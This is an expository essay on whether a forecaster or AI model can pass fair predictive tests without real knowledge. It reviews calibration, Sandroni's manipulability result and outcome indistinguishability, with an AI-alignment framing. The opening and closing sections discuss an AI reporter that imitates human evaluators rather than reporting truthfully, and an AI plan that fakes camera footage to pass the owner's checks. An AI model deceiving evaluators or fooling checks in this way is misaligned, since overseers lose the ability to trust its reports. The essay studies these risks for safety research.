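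The arithmetic experiment, in which the method roughly halved how often models accepted a user's wrong sums, is closer to the problem of the two reporters. In training, a label showed how much the evaluator rewarded agreement. Rejecting a wrong sum always earned 1 point, and accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on the label. When the model was used, the label showed a reward of 0 for agreeing. The model had never seen that label, but training had already favoured rejecting wrong sums whenever the reward for agreeing was below 1, so a model that had learned to do this at 0.5 only had to continue at 0.

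For the vault, this would be like training the reporter with evaluators who vary in how much tampering they catch, then telling it that its evaluator catches everything. The reporter might translate directly, simulate the most careful evaluator from training, or simulate the most careful one it can model. All three strategies would get the same training score if no evaluator in training could catch the AI's best tricks.

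Much depends on whether the model represents the limit of what people can check. The predictor may represent a picture in front of the lens that a person would spot in much the same way as one that nobody would spot. A reporter that was accurate about only one of them would then need some additional way to tell them apart. But a model that has learned from human writing, or has to predict what people will do, probably already represents fairly accurately what people would notice, which is the information the human simulator needs.

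Experiments can get closer to this limit. Mallen's team describes an approach called sandwiching, in which the people who label the data know less than the model and the people who grade the results know more. One could train a reporter on labels from people the tampering fools, and see whether it repeats their mistakes. If reporters kept giving the true answer as the gap between labellers and graders widened, the optimists would have much better evidence than they do now. That result would be evidence against reporters imitating the labellers, but it wouldn't rule out reporters imitating the best-informed person. Such a reporter would still get every question right, because someone has to know the answer to grade it.

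## Whether a forecaster who knows nothing can pass every fair predictive test

A tester who knows nothing about meteorology can grade weather forecasts by comparing them with what happened. But economists and computer scientists, who have studied such tests since the 1990s, have found that for a large class of fair tests, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be almost certain of passing. Passing one of these tests therefore doesn't prove that the forecaster understands the weather, so it can't replace a checkable witness as proof of knowledge.

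### A test that lasts one day

Suppose the tester asks for tomorrow's chance of rain, and rejects the forecaster if he gave the actual outcome a probability below 0.1. A forecaster who knows the true probability passes at least 90% of the time, because he fails only when an outcome with a true probability below 0.1 occurs. But a forecaster who knows nothing can pass every time by always saying 0.5.

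The tester can't reject a forecaster just for saying 0.5, because that may be the true probability. A longer test seems more promising, since someone who forecasts a 0.5 chance of rain every day in a desert will soon be clearly wrong.

### Calibration

The best-known long test checks whether it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecaster said 30%, and likewise for every other number he uses. If so, he is calibrated. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, measure this with the score

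C = Σ (ρ(p) − p)² · n(p)/t,

where t is the number of days, n(p) is the number of days on which he forecast p, and ρ(p) is the share of those days on which it rained. The sum runs over all the forecasts p that he uses, and he is calibrated if C approaches zero in the long run.

Some bad forecasters fail calibration tests. Optimistic pundits studied by the psychologist Philip Tetlock gave a probability of 65% to rosy scenarios that came true 15% of the time. But if rainy and dry days alternate, someone who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated. A forecaster who says 90% before every rainy day and 10% before every dry one is not, even though his forecasts are far more useful.

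Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can be calibrated whatever the weather does. He has to randomize his forecasts, because any fixed rule would fail if it rained after every forecast below 0.5 and stayed dry after every other forecast. *Expressible inspections* (Hu and Shmaya, 2013) gives an example of how randomizing helps. In a simplified version of its test, the forecaster gets a penalty point if it rains after a forecast below 0.5 or stays dry after a forecast of 0.5 or more. Otherwise he gets a credit point. He fails if his penalties exceed his credits at the end by more than 3% of the days. A forecaster who always says 0.5 fails this test if it never rains.

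To pass it in ignorance, he says only 1/4 or 3/4 and keeps two tallies. H is his penalties minus his credits on days when he said 3/4, and L is the same for days when he said 1/4, with negative values counted as zero. He says 1/4 with probability H/(H + L), and 3/4 otherwise. (If both tallies are zero, he says 3/4.)

Suppose H = 6 and L = 2, so that H² + L² = 40 and he says 1/4 three times out of four. If it rains, H² + L² becomes 45 with probability 3/4 and 29 with probability 1/4, which averages 41. If it stays dry, it becomes 37 or 53 with the same probabilities, which again averages 41. H² + L² never grows by more than 1 a day on average, as long as the weather doesn't depend on that day's coin toss. So after 100,000 days it averages at most 100,000, and the chance that H + L exceeds 3,000, or 3% of the days, is at most about 2%.

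The tester could check calibration on days selected by a rule. If two dry days always alternate with two rainy days, a constant forecast of 0.5 is calibrated overall, on even-numbered days and on odd-numbered days. It fails on the days that follow two dry ones, because it always rains then. But Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that an ignorant forecaster can pass the tests for all the rules that a computer program could apply, all at once. The proof guarantees only that his past forecasts will eventually fit the past weather, and he may still have no idea what comes next.

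### Why a better test doesn't help

Sandroni (2003), in *The reproducible properties of correct forecasts*, showed that tests other than calibration have the same problem. His theorem covers any test that lasts a fixed number of days, n, and then passes or fails the forecaster based on the forecasts and the outcomes. The test must also meet a condition for every probability distribution P over the 2^n possible sequences of wet and dry days: if P is true, a forecaster who announces the correct probabilities under P must pass with probability at least 1 − ε. For any such test, some randomised way of forecasting passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence.

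The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and Nature, the usual name for whatever produces the weather. The forecaster wins if he passes.

1. Suppose Nature has to reveal its strategy first. It may choose the sequence at random, so its strategy is a list of probabilities for the 2^n sequences.
2. That list is itself a probability distribution P, and the forecaster can announce the daily probabilities that follow from it.
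3. P is now the truth, and the test passes the truth whatever it is, so he wins with probability at least 1 − ε.
4. By the minimax theorem, neither player in such a game loses anything by revealing a randomised strategy first. The forecaster therefore has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − ε against every sequence Nature could choose.

(The usual minimax theorem is for games with finitely many strategies. A forecast can be any number between 0 and 1, so Sandroni uses a more general version due to Fan.)

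The forecaster's strategy depends on the test but not on the weather. For the one-day test, he says 0.5. The result relies crucially on the assumption that the tester must pass the true theory, whatever it is. Any strategy Nature might use against the forecaster is then a theory he could have passed by announcing.

The forecaster also has to know the test. But the tester gains little by keeping it secret if the forecaster knows the odds of the tester choosing each of several fair tests, because a random choice among fair tests is also a fair test. Proper scoring rules don't solve the problem either. They can show which of two forecasters did better, but to pass or fail a single forecaster, the tester must decide what score is good enough, which depends on how predictable the weather is.

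The result also holds for tests with no deadline. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, extend it to tests that may reject a forecaster at any time, provided they use only the outcomes and forecasts up to that point. Shmaya extends it to essentially any test based on the forecasts actually made and the outcomes, even if the verdict comes only after infinitely many days.

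A good record is still some evidence of knowledge. A forecaster who has never heard of the test, or has no interest in gaming it, probably didn't pass by using Sandroni's strategy. But we can't rule that out from the record alone.

### Forecasting the factors of a number

Sandroni's theorem puts no limit on how long the forecaster may compute. This matters because Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, construct a quick, fair test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only if he could factor large numbers.

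Each outcome is a bit, 1 for rain and 0 for dry, and the sequence could spell out a number followed by its prime factors, such as 100011, 111 and 101 for 35, 7 and 5. If it doesn't, the forecaster passes. If it does, a program multiplies the probabilities he gave to the actual bits of the factors, and he fails if the product is below ε. With ε = 0.05, a forecaster who said 0.5 for each of the last six bits would fail, because his product is 1/64.

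The test is fair. Suppose the true probability that 35 will be followed by its factors is q. A forecaster who knows q fails only if q is below ε and the factors still appear, and they appear with probability q. The same holds for every other number, so his total chance of failing is below ε.

A forecaster who knows nothing can be sure of passing only if he gives every number's factors a probability of at least ε. Anyone could then use him to factor numbers. You tell him that the outcomes so far spell out a number m, draw the next bits at random with the probabilities he forecasts, and multiply to check whether you have factors of m. With ε = 0.05, this takes at most 20 attempts on average. Nobody has published a practical way to factor thousand-digit numbers on an ordinary computer.

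The procedure is a knowledge extractor, much like Tompa's for the machine that computes square roots. The test is hard to pass without knowledge because some of the outcomes are witnesses for an NP relation.

Fortnow and Vohra also build a test whose outcomes can encode a conversation in Shamir's interactive proof. A forecaster who could always pass it while knowing nothing could act as the prover, and so solve any problem in PSPACE. More generally, a tester with somewhat more computing time than the forecaster can write a test that defeats him. She runs his program and, for each day, picks the outcome he considers no more likely than the other. After ten days, he has given the resulting sequence a probability of at most 1/1,024. Her test fails a forecaster if that sequence occurs and he gave it a probability below ε, and passes him otherwise. The test is still fair to someone who knows the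 true probabilities, because his chance of failing is below ε.

Hu and Shmaya construct a computable test that no computable strategy can game, however long it runs. But they also show that a forecaster able to solve the halting problem, which no computer program can do, could game every computable test.

### When Nature has to be efficient too

Chung, Lui and Pass seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Can theories be tested?* (2013). They call a test complete if a forecaster who knows Nature's distribution passes with high probability, and sound if an uninformed one passes only with small probability. They prove that if Nature is a polynomial-time algorithm, a completely uninformed polynomial-time forecaster can pass any complete polynomial-time test with high probability.

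Fortnow and Vohra's slower tests are consistent with this. For any fixed time limit, they can defeat every forecaster who works within it. But Chung and colleagues let the uninformed forecaster depend on the test, so he may exceed that limit if he still takes only polynomial time.

The factoring test is harder to reconcile with the theorem. Fortnow and Vohra point out that Nature could pick two large primes at random and output their product, then the primes. This takes very little computation, yet any forecaster who passes the test against this Nature can factor products of large primes on average, so factoring would be easy if the theorem covered this case.

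The conflict disappears if "Nature is a polynomial-time algorithm" means that an efficient program can compute each day's odds from the earlier outcomes alone. This reading is an inference from comparing the two results, but some restriction of this kind must apply unless factoring is easy. Once the product has appeared, the next bits are certain. Nature can produce them because it chose the primes, but a program that sees only the product would have to factor it. This Nature is therefore easy to run and hard to forecast, like the machine in Goldwasser and colleagues' example that multiplies two primes and erases them, except that Nature keeps the primes.

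An efficient test can thus catch an efficient charlatan when outcomes depend on a hidden fact that nobody can easily work out from the public record, and that fact later becomes public. Real weather depends on things that nobody has measured, but they don't usually become known later in a form as easy to check as a pair of primes.

### Asking for a whole theory

A daily forecaster never has to say what he would have forecast if the weather had been different. The tester could ask for these conditional forecasts in advance, such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will also rain the day after". She could then reject him partly for what he says about weather that hasn't happened.

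Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test of this general kind that passes the true theory and that no ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing. An earlier test by Dekel and Feinberg, which illustrates the idea, assigns each theory a small set of infinite sequences that is certain to include the actual sequence if the theory is true. Few other theories give that set any chance of including the actual sequence, so the test is hard to pass without knowing the true theory.

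An ignorant forecaster can still pass a test with a fixed deadline, even if he has to submit his entire theory. Without a deadline, the tester can reject a theory after finitely many days but can never finally accept it. Foster and Vohra note that an ignorant forecaster may last an extremely long time before he fails, and that how long depends on his strategy.

Another test requires the theory to rule something out, as the philosopher Karl Popper required of scientific theories. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Falsifiability*, examine this requirement with an urn that contains balls of up to 100 colours. An expert receives 1 for declaring at least one colour impossible, but loses 50 if a ball of that colour is drawn. If he has seen the urn, he can name the least likely colour, whose probability is at most 1/100, and expect to gain at least 0.5. If he hasn't, naming his favourite colour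 could leave him with −49, but he can still expect to gain 0.5 by picking one of the 100 colours at random, because he has only a 1 in 100 chance of ruling out the colour that is drawn, whichever it is.

They prove a similar result for theories about unlimited sequences of data. In *Redeeming Falsifiability?*, Whitmeyer and Zhang (2023) reply that falsifiability does separate experts from non-experts if experts can gather more information to refine what they know.

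Popper requires a theory to be falsifiable. Gradwohl and Shmaya also require that when data contradict the theory, there is a short proof that they do. Suppose a theory holds that a town's residents belong to three clans, and that members of the same clan never trade with each other. If the records show that four people all trade with one another, those four names are a short proof that the theory is wrong. But some patterns of trade contain no such group of four and are still incompatible with three clans, and there may be no short proof of that. The theory is therefore falsifiable in Popper's sense but may not meet the stricter requirement.

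This requirement brings back a checkable witness. The input is the theory and the data, and the witness is the proof that they contradict each other. Such a witness can show only that a theory is wrong, and the requirement also excludes theories that might be true. It doesn't stop the charlatan with the urn either, because one ball of the forbidden colour is already a very short proof of contradiction.

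### Fewer theories, or more forecasters

The tester may already know something about the process. *Testable forecasts* (Pomatto, 2021) uses the word "paradigm" for the set of theories the tester allows, and works out which paradigms make a good test possible.

In one simple case, the chance of rain is the same every day, but the tester doesn't know what it is. The forecaster must name one number in advance. The tester compares him with an imaginary forecaster who starts by treating all possible chances as equally likely and learns from the record, so that after nine rainy days he gives rain on the tenth day a probability of 10/11. The real forecaster passes if his number gives the whole sequence a higher probability than the imaginary forecaster does. Suppose the true chance is 1/2 and the test lasts 10,000 days. A forecaster who knows the true chance passes about 99.7% of the time, while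 one who picks a number at random passes about 3%.

The test works because the imaginary forecaster, who changes his mind as he learns, is very different from every theory in the paradigm. Pomatto proves more generally that a paradigm is testable if and only if some weighted average of its theories is far enough from each of them. If the tester allows every theory, every average is itself an allowed theory, and she faces Sandroni's problem again.

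The tester must be right about the paradigm. If it wrongly excludes seasonal patterns, a forecaster who knows that it rains more in winter will fail. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) lets the tester start with probabilities over theories instead of excluding any. The test sometimes rejects forecasters who know the truth, but in those cases the tester would have learned the true odds quickly without them.

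A test that compares two forecasters needs no paradigm. If it rains on 40 of 50 days, someone who said 0.8 every day gave the sequence a probability about 15,000 times higher than someone who said 0.5. A charlatan is unlikely to gain such a lead over a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. The ratio of the charlatan's probability for the sequence to the true one averages at most 1, so it has at most a 1 in 100 chance of reaching 100. Al-Najjar and Weinstein use such comparisons to identify the informed forecaster within a fixed time, unless the two make nearly the same forecasts.

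But comparing two forecasters assumes that one of them knows the truth. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if the tester wants to select only informed forecasters, two ignorant forecasters can still pass without coordinating, whatever the data. Kavaler and Smorodinsky (2019) showed that no test can always rank the correct forecaster above every possible rival.

### Outcomes that look real

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, ask whether outcomes simulated from a forecaster's probabilities look like real ones. In their main example, a medical board inspects a program that estimates each patient's chance of surviving five years. The board sees a patient's file with either the real outcome or one decided by tossing a coin weighted by the program's estimate. The program passes if the board cannot tell which kind of outcome it was shown.

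In symbols, i is a patient, o the real outcome and õ the simulated one. A is any method of inspection from an agreed class, and it answers 0 or 1. The program satisfies the definition if, for every A in the class,

|Pr[A(i, o) = 1] − Pr[A(i, õ) = 1]| ≤ ε.

Suppose A answers 1 for patients over 80 who survive. If 10% of the patients are over 80 and 30% of those survive, A answers 1 for 3% of the real cases. If the program gives patients over 80 a 50% chance of survival on average, A answers 1 for 5% of the simulated cases. The difference is 0.02, so the program fails if ε is 0.01.

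A doesn't have to be a test that the truth always passes. It could respond to the difference between two hospitals' survival rates without specifying how large that difference should be. The program only has to produce the same answers as reality.

The board may have one of four levels of access. It may see only files and outcomes, also see the program's estimate for each patient in the sample, request estimates for any patient it can describe, or read the program's code. Dwork and colleagues prove that a suitable program exists at every level, however complicated reality is. They build it by repeatedly finding an inspection that detects a difference and correcting the program, until no inspection does.

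At the first two levels, a program of size s/ε², up to a constant factor, is enough, where s is the size of the inspections. At the third, the bound is s·q^O(1/ε²), where q is the number of questions the board may ask, and with access to the code it can be far larger. Some of this increase in size seems unavoidable. If a program has to answer easy and hard versions of a problem, the board can use its answers to the easy ones to check the harder ones, and continue up to problems far too hard for the board to solve alone. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least be able to query a program, because records of its past predictions allow only weaker tests.

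But a program can satisfy the definition and still be wrong. Suppose half of the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, and no efficient computation can tell from the files who is who. A program that gives everyone a 50% chance of survival then passes every efficient inspection. Its forecasts capture some information, because their average is right, and they may even be as good as any efficient program could produce from those files. But the forecast is wrong for every patient, and better information, such as a new blood test, could reveal this.

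### When the forecaster is an AI model

Sandroni's tester sees only forecasts and outcomes, but the developers of an AI model also have its code and weights. They might find that its forecasts depend on tallies like H and L and a random number, and never on the satellite data. They could also alter the satellite data and see whether the forecasts change. Two forecasters with the same record could give different results under these checks, so inspection can reveal some charlatans that the record can't. It would be much harder to recognise a subtler strategy in a large network. The theorems show only that such strategies exist, not that training tends to produce them.

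Developers can freeze a copy of a model and run it on any weather history, including ones that haven't happened, which amounts to having its whole theory. That makes tests like Olszewski and Sandroni's possible in principle, but they may still take impractically long. Freezing the model also doesn't rule out a lucky choice among theories, because the randomness could have entered during training, before anyone looked at the weights.

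Access to the weights doesn't remove the limitations of the other methods. Testers can use the weights to find which theories a model can represent, but not whether the truth is among them, so they still have to justify any restriction on the theories. Access does make comparison more flexible, because developers can compare a model with a copy that never receives the satellite data. If the original predicts much better on new days, it is probably using that data. Developers can also rerun a model to prove that it contradicts the record, but only if it gave what happened a probability of zero. Language models normally give every possible next word at least a tiny probability, so strict falsification would rarely apply to them.

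Reading the code corresponds to the highest of Dwork and colleagues' four levels, but even at that level an incorrect model can pass every inspection in the agreed class. The inspections also test only for differences between real and simulated outcomes, which for the SmartVault are videos. Passing them, like getting a perfect Brier score, would therefore show only that the predictor is good at predicting what the camera records.

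Conditional predictions might help the owner more. The predictor takes a sequence of actions as input, so she could add actions to the AI's plan, such as having a robot arm drag the stone across a pane of glass. A diamond would scratch the pane, while a glass copy probably wouldn't leave much of a mark. If a picture were hanging in front of the lens, the predicted video might not show the arm. She could carry out a few of these additions in the real vault to check the predictions.

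This would fail if the AI's plan also produced a fake image of the arm and the scratch, because the predictor would then correctly forecast the fake. Such a plan is more likely if she accepts only plans whose predicted video shows a scratch, since the search will then look for any actions that make a scratch appear in the video. She would do better to choose the added actions after the search has finished and keep the results out of the next search.
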